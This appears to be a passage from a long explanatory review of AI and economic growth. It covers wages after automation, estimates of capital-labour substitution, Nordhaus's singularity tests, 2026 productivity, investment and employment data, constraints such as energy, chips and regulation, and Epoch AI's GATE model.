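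A similar hope rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or give 10 haircuts an hour, and a person can write one report or give one haircut. The AI system gives up ten reports for each haircut it gives, so a person can spend the hour giving a haircut and trade it for up to ten reports, instead of writing just one.

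The principle is correct, but it does not mean that AI would leave essential work to people. Restrepo notes that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. The AI economy would also give haircuts, and since it would give up ten reports for each one, nobody could charge more than ten reports for a haircut.

Comparative advantage also guarantees only that trade leaves people no worse off than they would be without it, using the land and tools they own. This doesn't protect a farmer who rents a field if a data centre offers ten times the rent. The farmer would still have a comparative advantage in something, but it might not pay enough to live on.

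### Could wages fall below subsistence?

In Hanson's 2001 model, wages fall along with the price of computers, fast enough to cut a $50,000 salary to about $1,600 within a decade.

Matthew Barnett gives a more general argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). In the short run, AI workers might multiply much faster than the railways, factories and other capital they need. With a capital exponent of one third, a thousandfold increase in the workforce would cut wages by 90% if other capital stayed the same. Barnett thinks faster innovation could well outweigh this for many years, and AI workers would also help build the missing capital.

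The long-run argument is that innovation must eventually end, and that wages will then fall. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Without further innovation, adding workers and machines to the same land lowers wages, as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution. Wages could not stay below what a person needed to survive back then, because hunger reduced the number of workers, but AI workers could keep multiplying at wages that would not feed a human.

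Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. These are personal guesses, and the outcome depends heavily on how scarce land becomes. If land's share of income stayed at 5%, the combined stock of workers and machines would have to grow about 10^34-fold for wages to fall from $50,000 to $1,000. If the share were 50%, a 2,500-fold increase would be enough.

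However, the average wage doesn't show whether everyone can afford food. If land's share of output stays constant, rents rise as fast as output, so a plot that rents for $200 a year today would rent for $200,000 if output grew a thousandfold. Farmers could grow more food on each plot, but someone whose wage had stagnated might still be unable to afford it. The danger is therefore greater than land's effect on average wages suggests, though it would arise only in an economy far larger than today's.

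### Work that only people can do

If customers want a person to do something, no amount of compute can replace that person, so Restrepo's cap does not apply. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which people value because it involves human struggle and achievement. They add that such services need not stop the economy from growing, as long as growth does not require more of them.

*What remains scarce after AGI*, a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, discusses the "relational sector" as something that might stay scarce. Korinek, whose *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the four scenarios for policymakers, has suggested that work in child care, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI could remain in demand.

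Even a small sector of human-made services could support high wages. Suppose it accounted for 5% of GDP and all of this went to workers. If output per worker were 100 times today's level, average pay would be about eight times what it is now, although the labour share would have fallen from 60% to 5%.

People can keep spending money on an old product after a better one replaces it for most uses. Trammell and Korinek note that motor vehicles took over most of the work horses did, but total spending on horses has not approached zero. They also say that economic theory cannot predict how much people will pay for old-fashioned human services.

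Restrepo doubts that a preference for people would be very strong. Parents might insist on a human doctor today, but they probably wouldn't keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor. This argument is persuasive for medicine, where the patient's health matters most, but less so for a football match. Korinek and Suh mention jobs that society might reserve for people, such as judge and priest, and find that wages could keep growing if there were enough of these jobs. But if machines became much fairer judges than people, it might be hard to justify keeping human judges.

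Thompson and colleagues also question Restrepo's assumption of constant returns, which covers consumers' tastes as well as production. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their income on health care, education and entertainment, and less on goods they already have enough of. They may also want creative or challenging work for its own sake. These changes could raise demand for human services, but scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth in a way Restrepo's model leaves out.

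### What would happen to today's workers?

Restrepo claims that workers are better off in the AGI economy than in one that has no compute at all. Thompson and colleagues object that today's economy is already partly automated, and that moving from partial to full automation might make workers worse off.

The earlier example with 100 workers and 1,000 machines shows how both sides can be right. Workers' total pay is 100 when machines can do none of the tasks, about 443 when machines can do 75% of them, and 100 when machines can do them all. Workers then earn as much as they did before automation, but less than a quarter of what they earned at the peak.

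The path of wages also depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms in Restrepo's model automate a job gradually, and its workers have time to move to other tasks. Total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and AI systems learn new tasks in sudden steps, firms automate each task as soon as they can. Workers who do the last essential tasks earn a premium for their scarcity, but it disappears suddenly once AI can do those tasks too.

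Lichtenberg sees a resemblance to the American building trades in 2026. Construction workers on data centre projects earned about $81,800 a year on average, 32% more than those on other projects. The premium may simply reflect a building boom, but capable robots could also end this kind of gain.

Averages can also hide large differences between workers. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model with different levels of skill, wages keep rising for the shrinking group who can still do what machines cannot, while everyone else's pay falls to what it costs to hire a machine. Research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, cited by Thompson and colleagues, finds that wages have tended to fall when automation takes over the most expert parts of a job.

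### Who would own the machines?

If most income went to capital, living standards would depend mainly on who owned it or received a share of its returns. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, but most people to become much better off because they also have other income, such as returns on investments. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in this view, but their view is consistent with the models. In an article for Epoch AI, Barnett also lists dividends, government support and charity as ways to live well without a wage.

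Even small savings could matter a great deal. In Korinek and Suh's model, after full automation, capital earns 40% a year net of depreciation and output grows by 18% a year. A person with $10,000 invested could spend $2,200 in the first year and raise that by 18% every year. After 20 years they could spend about $60,000 a year, while a person with nothing invested would have only a stagnant wage.

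This calculation assumes that savers can buy machines at cost. If share prices rose in anticipation of the boom, the existing owners would receive much of the gain and later buyers would earn less. Korinek and Suh find that owners of compute may earn very high returns while it is scarce, but that these returns fall to the level of those on other capital once firms have built enough compute.

Ownership is very unequal today. Lichtenberg reports that Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, has warned that AI could concentrate wealth further. Fink says the richest 1% of American households own more than the bottom 90%, and 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets. One of the remedies he proposes is for more people to invest, which would benefit BlackRock.

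Restrepo also mentions that governments could tax the gains to fund a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share out its returns. In an economy that produced many times as much as today's, even a modest share would support people well.

Such a policy would need political support, and Thompson and colleagues fear that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power. Workers might have less power to resist than they do now. Restrepo argues that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that in an AGI economy this would have no noticeable effect.

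## Do the data show capital becoming a substitute for labour?

Machines might already be close enough substitutes for workers to raise growth on their own, even though they cannot yet do every job. Economists check this by estimating the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour and, less directly, by looking at measures such as the labour share and productivity growth.

### How economists estimate the elasticity

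Most estimates come from how firms change their mix of machines and workers when wages rise relative to the rental price of machines.

σ is hard to estimate because technology changes along with prices, and firms also buy machines when better ones are invented. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, reports that capital grew 1.7% a year faster than labour in the American private sector between 1987 and 2021, while wages rose 0.9% a year relative to the rental price of capital. These figures imply a σ of almost 2 if technology favoured neither input. But a σ of 0.5 fits equally well if technology raised labour's productivity about 2.5 percentage points a year faster than capital's. Economists proved in the 1970s that such data cannot separate the two explanations, so every estimate depends on an assumption about how technology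 changed.

Young assumes that shocks to the productivity of different inputs are unrelated to one another and estimates an elasticity of around one half. Jones and Tonetti give Young's range as 0.4 to 0.5.

With TFP growing by only 0.6% a year over the period, an elasticity that low implies that capital became about 0.9% less productive each year, although hardly anyone thinks machines got worse. Only an elasticity above 1.38 would avoid this implication. Young suggests that the cause is automation, which spreads capital over more tasks, as in the task-based model described earlier. In Young's best-fitting model, this shift explains a sixth of TFP growth, or a third at most. In the second-best-fitting model, it could explain all TFP growth.

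### Correcting for publication bias

In the largest review of the evidence, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average is 0.9, close enough to one to make the Cobb-Douglas function look reasonable, but Gechert and colleagues argue that this average is much too high.

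One reason is publication bias. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, so a researcher who finds one will usually try another method. A researcher whose estimate is far too high has no similar warning. Suppose the true value is 0.5 and four imprecise studies find −0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.5. The average of all four is 0.5, but if the negative result is not published, the average of the other three is 0.83.

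The published studies show signs of this kind of selection, since their less precise estimates tend to be larger. Without selection, imprecise estimates would be too high as often as too low. Gechert and colleagues use this pattern to estimate that a perfectly precise study would find about 0.5 on average. Four other correction methods give results between 0.43 and 0.55.

They then give more weight to studies with better methods, which lowers the figure to 0.3, with an upper limit of 0.6. Favouring studies that compare industries instead of countries, and that use data on the cost of capital as well as on wages, is enough to produce this result. Estimates based on the cost of capital average 0.4, while those based on wages average 0.8.

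Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that "best practice" is subjective, so 0.3 is less secure than 0.5. Young also cites a separate review of American studies, which gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. The reviews differ on how far σ is below one, but neither supports a value above one.

### The case for a value above one

Some well-known explanations of the falling labour share hold only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above one. In 2014 Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman showed that wealth had grown much faster than income in rich countries since 1970. Capital's share of income had also risen, so they inferred that σ was above one.

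In the CES formula, capital's share of income is proportional to (K/Y)^ρ if capital's own productivity stays constant. Suppose capital receives 30% of income and then grows by half relative to output. With σ at 1.25, its share rises to 32.5%. With σ at 0.5, its share falls to 20%, because the return on each unit of capital drops by more than half.

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, also writing in 2014, argued that the falling price of investment goods such as computers had led firms around the world to replace workers with machines. This explanation also fails if σ is below one, since cheaper capital would then raise the labour share.

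Both inferences have weaknesses. Piketty and Zucman measured wealth at market prices, so their measure rises with house prices even if no houses are built. Karabarbounis and Neiman got their high estimate by comparing countries, which Gechert and colleagues consider the less reliable approach, and later critics attributed the estimate to statistical biases.

Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval tried to avoid such problems in *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021) by starting from data on individual American factories. When wages rise, a factory may use more machines, and customers may switch to factories that already use many. Their method includes both responses and gives an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing. At that elasticity, capital accumulation alone would have raised labour's share in manufacturing, so something else must have lowered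 it.

### What has happened to the labour share

The labour share in the American nonfarm business sector has fallen by about 13 percentage points since 1960, mostly after 2000. In Young's figures for the private sector, which come from a different official source, the labour share averaged 62% between 1987 and 2004 and 57% between 2004 and 2021.

Part of the fall in labour's share may come from how it is measured. Statisticians have to decide how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for work and how much is a return on the van and tools. National accounts also treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves, and count this rent as capital income. The nonfarm business figures leave out owner-occupied homes, so this rent cannot explain the decline in those figures. But they do include the cost of replacing worn-out capital in capital's share, even though owners cannot spend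 that money. This cost grows when firms switch from buildings to software that lasts only a few years.

It is less clear that the labour share has fallen outside the United States. Karabarbounis and Neiman found a fall in most countries from the early 1980s, but Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton showed in 2020 that many countries' company accounts include housing. When they removed it, they found that the labour share had been fairly stable in most other rich countries. Firms in these countries buy much the same computers and robots as American firms, so cheaper machines alone are unlikely to explain the American decline.

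### Other reasons for a falling labour share

Companies with more market power can charge higher prices relative to their costs. If workers receive 60% of income and every firm raises its prices by 10% without changing pay or production, the labour share drops to 54.5%, even though machines have replaced no workers.

Firms can also buy what their own workers used to make. Mertens and Schoefer (2024) find in data from Germany and 11 other countries that firms shift from labour towards bought-in parts and services as they grow. This shift accounts for between a third and a half of the fall in the labour share at growing firms. The rest comes from higher prices relative to costs and from wages below what workers add to output. If the parts are imported, the shift appears as an effect of trade. Economists have also blamed the falling labour share on slower productivity growth and an ageing workforce.

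Automation is probably part of the explanation too, but it can lower the labour share while capital and labour remain gross complements, as in the earlier example with 100 workers and 1,000 machines. We would therefore expect a falling labour share if σ were above one, but also in several other cases. To show gross substitution, economists would need evidence that adding capital lowers labour's share when the list of automated tasks stays the same.

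### Why past estimates may not apply to AI

The estimates so far treat all capital as one input. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) objects that a total that combines buildings, lorries and software reveals little about AI. It also argues that the elasticity for a whole economy can differ greatly from the elasticity inside a firm.

Studies that separate types of capital find large differences in how easily each substitutes for labour. *Is Software Eating the World?* uses data on Korean firms and estimates an elasticity of substitution with labour of 0.6 for equipment and 1.6 for software. The labour share fell within firms as their software improved, and production moved towards firms that used more software. Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, which studies European countries, likewise finds that information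 technology and intellectual property together are gross substitutes for labour, while traditional capital is a gross complement.

These results are the best evidence that some capital already behaves as the models of rapid growth require. They seem to conflict with the falling share of income that goes to computers, which Jones and Tonetti take as a sign of an elasticity below one. But that share measures payments to hardware across a whole economy, where cheaper computers may have led firms to spend more on software. The Korean and European estimates are also subject to the identification problem. If firms buy software because it can do new tasks, a study that ignores this will overestimate the elasticity.

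Even a reliable estimate of the elasticity of substitution reflects only the machines that existed at the time. Before mechanical switching, a telephone company facing higher wages could do little to replace its operators, so the measured elasticity would have been close to zero, although the new technology later allowed the company to replace nearly all of them. Feder (2026) allows for gradual change of this kind with a production function whose elasticity varies over time and between countries, but no such method can detect the effect of machines that have not yet been built.

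### Nordhaus's six tests

Other statistics might settle the matter if the elasticity cannot. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the American economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether growth driven by information technology was about to take off. He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year. The table gives the results from the paper's January 2017 draft and the July 2026 ratings from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a monthly update that covers three of the six tests.

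| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not tracked |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive | Mild to strong |
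| Productivity grows in ways statistics miss | Negative | Not tracked |

Nordhaus concluded that the data did not reliably show whether the elasticity, σ, differed from one. Stanford's researchers left this test out because timely estimates are hard to produce and interpret.

Productivity growth was the clearest evidence against capital becoming a substitute for labour. American total factor productivity growth peaked in the 1950s, slowed sharply after 1970 and averaged 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014.

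In Nordhaus's simulations, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. When he wrote, capital's share had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80% around 2100. By the second quarter of 2026, the share of nonfarm business income not going to labour had reached 47.2%. At the same pace, it would pass 80% in about 2096, close to the earlier projection.

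Nordhaus also expected capital, adjusted for its quality, to grow faster and faster relative to output, but it had fallen slowly relative to output since 1960. Stanford's researchers dropped this test because theory does not clearly predict whether the ratio of capital to output should rise or fall. In an AK model it stays constant, or falls if machines become more productive.

Information capital was becoming a larger share of total capital, mainly because of software and other intellectual property. The share of computers and similar equipment had recently declined. If past trends continued, information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

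The sixth test addresses the complaint that official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. If statisticians had overlooked large improvements in computers and software, the industries that use them would seem to produce more from the same inputs, so their measured TFP would rise quickly. Nordhaus found no such broad rise up to 2014.

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards products that were quickly getting cheaper, which would raise average growth. In data on 89 kinds of spending since 1929, spending had shifted slightly the other way, as Baumol's cost disease predicts. The effect was only about 0.1% a year.

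The extrapolations to 2100 assume that trends continue in a straight line, but the hypothesis is that those trends would break. They are more useful as a measure of how far the economy still was from a singularity than as forecasts of when one would arrive.

### What the later updates show

Researchers at Stanford, including Philip Trammell, added indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation, bringing the total to 12. For each indicator, they simulated how it would have moved after 2019 if it had fluctuated around its 2010 level. They call the evidence mild if the actual figure exceeds at least 80% of the simulations, and strong if it exceeds at least 95%.

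In July 2026, two of the 12 indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. Six therefore reached at least "mild", compared with the two or three expected by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. However, three of those six measure the growth of information capital in slightly different ways. Output, TFP and labour productivity, which measure growth directly, were all neutral. The researchers see no decisive evidence of a transformation. In an earlier version of the page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab described all its indicators as consistent with a takeoff, but not as proof of one.

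The strong rating for capital's share of income does not show that AI has changed anything. The simulations hold each indicator at its 2010 level, so a trend that started long before modern AI and then continued counts as evidence. The researchers chose this rule deliberately, and it makes sense if automation has been under way for decades.

A more specific indicator measures the share of an industry's sales that goes to capital across its whole supply chain. Suppose a factory sells a machine for $100. It pays $20 to its workers, keeps $30 for its owners and spends $50 on parts, and the parts maker splits its income equally between workers and owners. Capital then receives $55 of the $100. If capital's share reached 100% in some industry, machines would be making its products without any human labour, from raw materials to finished goods. Of the 12 indicators, this one comes closest to measuring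 whether machines can build machines. In electronics the share is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share for any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

### Productivity, investment and jobs in 2026

Economists disagree even about how fast American productivity grew in 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, told Fortune (2026) that it grew by about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade. In this view, companies have begun to benefit from years of reorganising their work around AI, though he added that only several more periods of strong growth would confirm a trend. An article from *The Economist*, reprinted in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, put the figure at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. Both figures are within the normal range for a rich country.

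It also matters whether productivity growth comes from rising output or falling hours. Productivity growth is roughly the growth of output minus the growth of hours worked, so 2.5% could mean that output grew by 4% and hours by 1.5%, or that output grew by 2% while hours fell by 0.5%. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that the recent gains have come mainly from falling hours, as in the recession year of 2009. In the 1990s, the gains came mainly from rising output from the start. This is a good reason to doubt that AI is repeating the computer boom, but a weaker reason to doubt that it is replacing labour, since hours would also fall if machines were taking over work. In that case, though, output growth should eventually speed up too.

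AI investment, by contrast, is exceptionally large. The five largest American technology firms spent $155 billion on capital projects in 2022. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that these firms spent $380 billion in 2025, and that forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026, which would be roughly 2.5% of American GDP. Wachter and Wachter argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so the spending shows how much the firms expect from AI, though not whether they are right.

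Building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone benefits from them later. The economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. This overstates the net effect, because many of the chips come from abroad and GDP leaves out imports. The effect on growth is also temporary. If spending rises by 1% of GDP in one year, it adds a percentage point to that year's growth, before subtracting imports, but adds nothing the following year if it stays at the new level.

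Studies of employment give mixed results. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement, but they found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no visible fall in the total number of workers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Even if AI caused the whole American gap, it would not change the national labour share much, because young workers in exposed jobs are too small a group.

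### How to tell a boom from replacement

An investment boom and the replacement of workers can look alike at first because both begin with heavy spending on machines, but the growth models imply that they should differ later.

| | Investment boom | Machines replacing labour |
|---|---|---|
| Growth after investment stops rising | Falls back | Stays high |
| Hours worked | Rise, especially in construction | Stagnate or fall while output speeds up |
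| Return on capital | Falls as capital accumulates | Stays high |
| Spending on AI as it gets cheaper | Shrinks relative to income | Grows relative to income |

The return on capital is the most direct evidence of whether an economy still has diminishing returns to capital, as in Solow's model, or behaves like an AK model. High profits at a few AI companies would not be enough to tell, since they could also come from market power or a temporary shortage of chips.

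The test of AI spending follows from the elasticity. If the price of AI services halves and customers buy three times as many, their spending on AI rises by half, which suggests that AI is replacing other inputs. If they buy only 50% more, spending falls by a quarter. The test should use what users pay for AI rather than spending on data centres, which reflects what investors hope users will pay. Spending could also rise because AI becomes able to do new tasks, so this test cannot fully separate substitution from automation either, but both would move income from workers to machines.

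### Would there be an early warning?

Growth could take decades to become explosive even if capital is already a good substitute for labour. In Nordhaus's example simulation, the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 1.25 from the start and the technology that makes capital more productive improves by 10% a year, but growth takes about 70 years to become explosive. Capital's share of income rises throughout, so observers would have decades of warning.

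In Trammell and Korinek's model of expensive robots, economists would get no warning from the usual statistics that capital was about to become a substitute for labour. Production is Cobb-Douglas until the first robot is worth building, so until then the labour share stays exactly constant and growth looks normal. It would be more useful to compare the cost of a robot with the wage of the person it could replace. In task-based models, the labour share can also remain stable for a long time while machines take over most tasks.

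Interest rates might react earlier because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, and will lend only at a high rate. The saving formula from the third section implies:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the real interest rate, δ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With η at 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 12% a year would raise the real interest rate by 20 percentage points. Stanford's tracker lists the ten-year real rate on American government bonds as mild evidence, since it is elevated but not clearly outside its historical range. Lenders evidently do not expect explosive growth throughout the next ten years.

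The signal is much weaker if they expect the acceleration only towards the end of the ten years. Growth of 12% in the last two years would raise average growth by two percentage points and the ten-year rate by about four. A smaller chance of the same acceleration would raise the ten-year rate by less, and heavy government borrowing could have a similar effect.

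## What could slow the acceleration, and what do forecasters expect?

Even if machines could do every job, an economy might lack the electricity, chips or factories to put them to work quickly. Governments might restrict the machines, firms might adopt them slowly, and customers might not want everything they could make. The simplest growth models leave out these constraints.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth and judged each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. Even so, if each had a one in ten chance of preventing explosive growth, and the nine were independent, there would be a 61% chance that at least one would prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the obstacles to be correlated, because AI good enough to overcome one would probably help with the others. They conclude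 that if AI learns to do most or all work this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

### Energy and materials

In the long run, the Earth has room for a much larger economy. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that solar power would allow energy use to grow about a thousandfold, a more cautious figure than Trammell and Korinek's. Built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Even if the economy never used land more efficiently, it could grow almost seventyfold before it filled all habitable land, which would take 16 years at 30% annual growth.

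How fast energy supply can grow is a tighter limit. Binder estimated that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation. If energy use had to rise in proportion to output, output could grow by only about 19% a year during that time. The economy could grow faster by shifting towards activities that use less energy.

AI uses a growing share of electricity. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists how large that share would become in the United States. The median forecast for 2030 was 4%, up from about 1% in 2024. If AI progressed rapidly, the median forecast was 7.4%, which would require AI's share to grow by about 40% a year.

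Scarce materials could also limit growth. Costlier mining and energy made little difference in Binder's supply-chain calculation, but it used industry averages, which could hide a shortage of one essential mineral.

### Chips

Erdil and Besiroglu ask how cheap AI workers would have to be for their growing number to cause explosive growth without any technical progress. Their answer is that the cost of one AI worker must be no higher than:

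$150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. If AI needs 10^15 computations a second to match a human brain, the chips for one AI worker cost about $15,000, and investing 20% of output is enough. If AI needs ten times as many, the economy would have to invest everything it produces.

The formula leaves out the cost of robot bodies. If each AI worker also needed a $100,000 robot, roughly the price of an industrial welding robot, the economy would have to invest 83% of its output. Robots that worked day and night could each replace several people, which would lower the 83%.

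Cheaper chips would make the condition easier to meet. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall takes about eight years. Thompson and colleagues are less optimistic, reporting that the performance of ordinary computer processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Performance per dollar improved by just 8% a year in 2008–2013. At that rate, a tenfold improvement would take about 30 years.

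The chips that run AI have done better, with more efficient hardware contributing a 45-fold gain to language models between 2014 and 2023, or about 50% a year. Thompson and colleagues expect these gains to slow too, as the parts of a chip approach the size of atoms. Better algorithms, which contributed a 22,000-fold gain over the same period, can make up for slower progress in chips. But algorithms also have theoretical limits. If neither improved, more computing power would require proportionally more money.

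### The time and cost of building

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that capital could accumulate fast enough for explosive growth, citing China, whose economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would be only twice as fast as growth in those best years, and AI could help build the capital. However, China could copy existing technology and buy machines from richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do.

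Recent investment in data centres shows that one sector can expand at an explosive rate. Capital spending by the five largest American technology firms grew by about 35% a year between 2022 and 2025. But the sector grew partly by drawing builders, equipment and electricity from the rest of the economy, and the economy as a whole could not grow that way.

### Regulation

Governments could restrict the training of very large AI systems, require human supervision of AI in certain work, or use copyright law to limit training data. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules would probably delay AI without stopping it. Countries would be reluctant to give up the economic and military benefits, and better algorithms would make AI cheaper to train and therefore harder to monitor.

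Their historical example is Britain's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting key machines. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and by the 1840s it had given up.

This example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from countries that want it. It is weaker evidence about countries that restrict AI at home. A law requiring a human doctor to approve every treatment would need no global treaty, and it would make approval a weak link.

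How much such laws would hold back output depends on how many tasks they cover. Suppose they reserved a quarter of all tasks for people, AI did the rest without limit, and every worker moved to a reserved task. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output would rise about sevenfold. Growth would average 22% a year if the change took ten years and 7% if it took thirty. Erdil and Besiroglu considered an elasticity of one third pessimistic in 2023, but Jones and Tonetti have since preferred 0.3. Jones and Tonetti's work somewhat strengthens all the objections that rely on bottlenecks.

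Milder rules might do little to slow growth. Karger and colleagues asked economists how a tax of $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy users of electricity for AI would affect GDP growth by 2030, and the median forecast was no effect.

### Slow adoption

When Karger and colleagues asked economists why impressive AI might raise growth only modestly, the most common answer was slow and uneven adoption, like that of electricity and computers. Generative AI assisted with about 3% of American working hours in 2024. Economists expect that share to be 10% in 2030, or 24% if AI progresses rapidly.

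Firms may also have good reasons to delay automation. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. General-purpose AI may spread faster, because its developer can divide the cost of training one system among many tasks and customers.

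Reliability is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the best AI systems matched human experts on GDPval, a test made up of realistic work tasks, but their effects on the economy were still small. The writer also gave AI systems three tasks from their own job, and none of the results was good enough to use. One system copied an article to a new website but invented all the footnotes.

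In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu mentioned invented references as a reason people might have to keep supervising AI. The problem evidently remained more than two years later, although AI systems have improved further since February.

Slow automation would not necessarily mean slow growth. When tasks are gross complements, the last ones are the most valuable to automate because they limit total output. The table shows how much output grows when machines take over one more percentage point of all tasks in a year, assuming that machines are plentiful and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

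| Tasks already automated | Growth from automating another 1% of all tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 56% |

In the earlier model of steady growth, machines took over 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year, and growth stayed at 2%. The two cases differ in whether automation slows as it reaches harder tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that it would slow enough. They think full automation would come at most 30 to 40 years after AI's first noticeable effect on the economy. If full automation made output 10,000 times as large, growth would average about 30% a year over 35 years, but only 12% over 80 years.

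Since 2023, AI has advanced very quickly at cognitive work while robots have remained far behind, which makes the longer path easier to imagine. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves called slow progress in robotics one of the more convincing reasons why explosive growth might not happen.

### Demand

In its post on the limits to growth, the Foundation for American Innovation argues that production cannot run far ahead of what people want to consume, and that even the rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they own. If the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, the economy would fill with factories whose products nobody bought, and profits would collapse.

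A limited appetite for one product need not limit the whole economy. In the post's own example, people who have had enough pizza buy hamburgers. Companies and governments may also want more machines for research, defence or space travel long after households have enough of everything. The argument for a slowdown is stronger if machines cannot supply the things people still want.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people would insist on human providers for 5% to 10% of today's tasks. If the share is 10% and the elasticity of substitution between the things people consume is 0.7, output could still grow about 2,000-fold, so they consider this preference a very weak objection to explosive growth. But if the elasticity is 0.3, output could grow only 27-fold. That would still allow more than a decade of explosive growth, but not the enormous expansion they describe.

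### How GATE joins compute, automation and investment

These limits affect one another. For example, faster growth pays for more chips, but buying them quickly raises their price. Epoch AI built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (2025), to simulate such connections across the world economy.

The first part of the model turns money into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. Society can buy chips or pay for research into better chips or better software. Better software makes all existing chips more useful, while better chip designs benefit only new ones. About 30% of the stock of chips wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Progress also slows as technology approaches its physical limits.

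The second part turns effective compute into automation. Once AI systems pass a certain threshold, every tenfold increase in the effective compute used to train the largest one automates the same number of additional tasks, until AI can do them all. The distance from the threshold to full automation, measured in factors of ten, is the "FLOP gap". If the gap is five, each tenfold increase automates a fifth of the tasks that people still did at the start. Compute that isn't used for training is used to run "digital workers", which do the automated tasks.

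As a rough calculation, if the stock of AI chips keeps doubling every ten months and software efficiency doubles every year, effective compute grows about 4.6-fold a year. It would then cross this gap in less than eight years if the gap is five orders of magnitude, or in about 15 years if it is ten. If spending on chips stopped growing and their price halved every two and a half years, while software efficiency still doubled every year, the same gaps would take about 12 and 24 years.

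The third part works out how much the economy produces and how much of that it invests. Output requires labour tasks, ordinary capital and a fixed resource such as land, and the tasks are gross complements. Building too quickly costs extra. For ordinary capital, the total cost of adding an amount I to an existing stock K is:

I + a × I² / (2K)

The parameter a is a length of time. If a is two years, expanding the stock by 10% a year costs 10% more than the normal price, and expanding it by 50% costs 50% more. For chips, the extra cost rises more steeply, because a new chip factory takes about two years to start production.

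*GATE* has no single forecast, since users can change more than forty parameters. In all the simulations, AI gradually turns labour into something the economy can accumulate, so growth moves towards that of an AK model. TFP stays constant. Research improves chips and software, but AI does not speed up invention anywhere else. Any acceleration in the model therefore comes from increasingly cheap substitutes for labour, as in Hanson's 2001 model.

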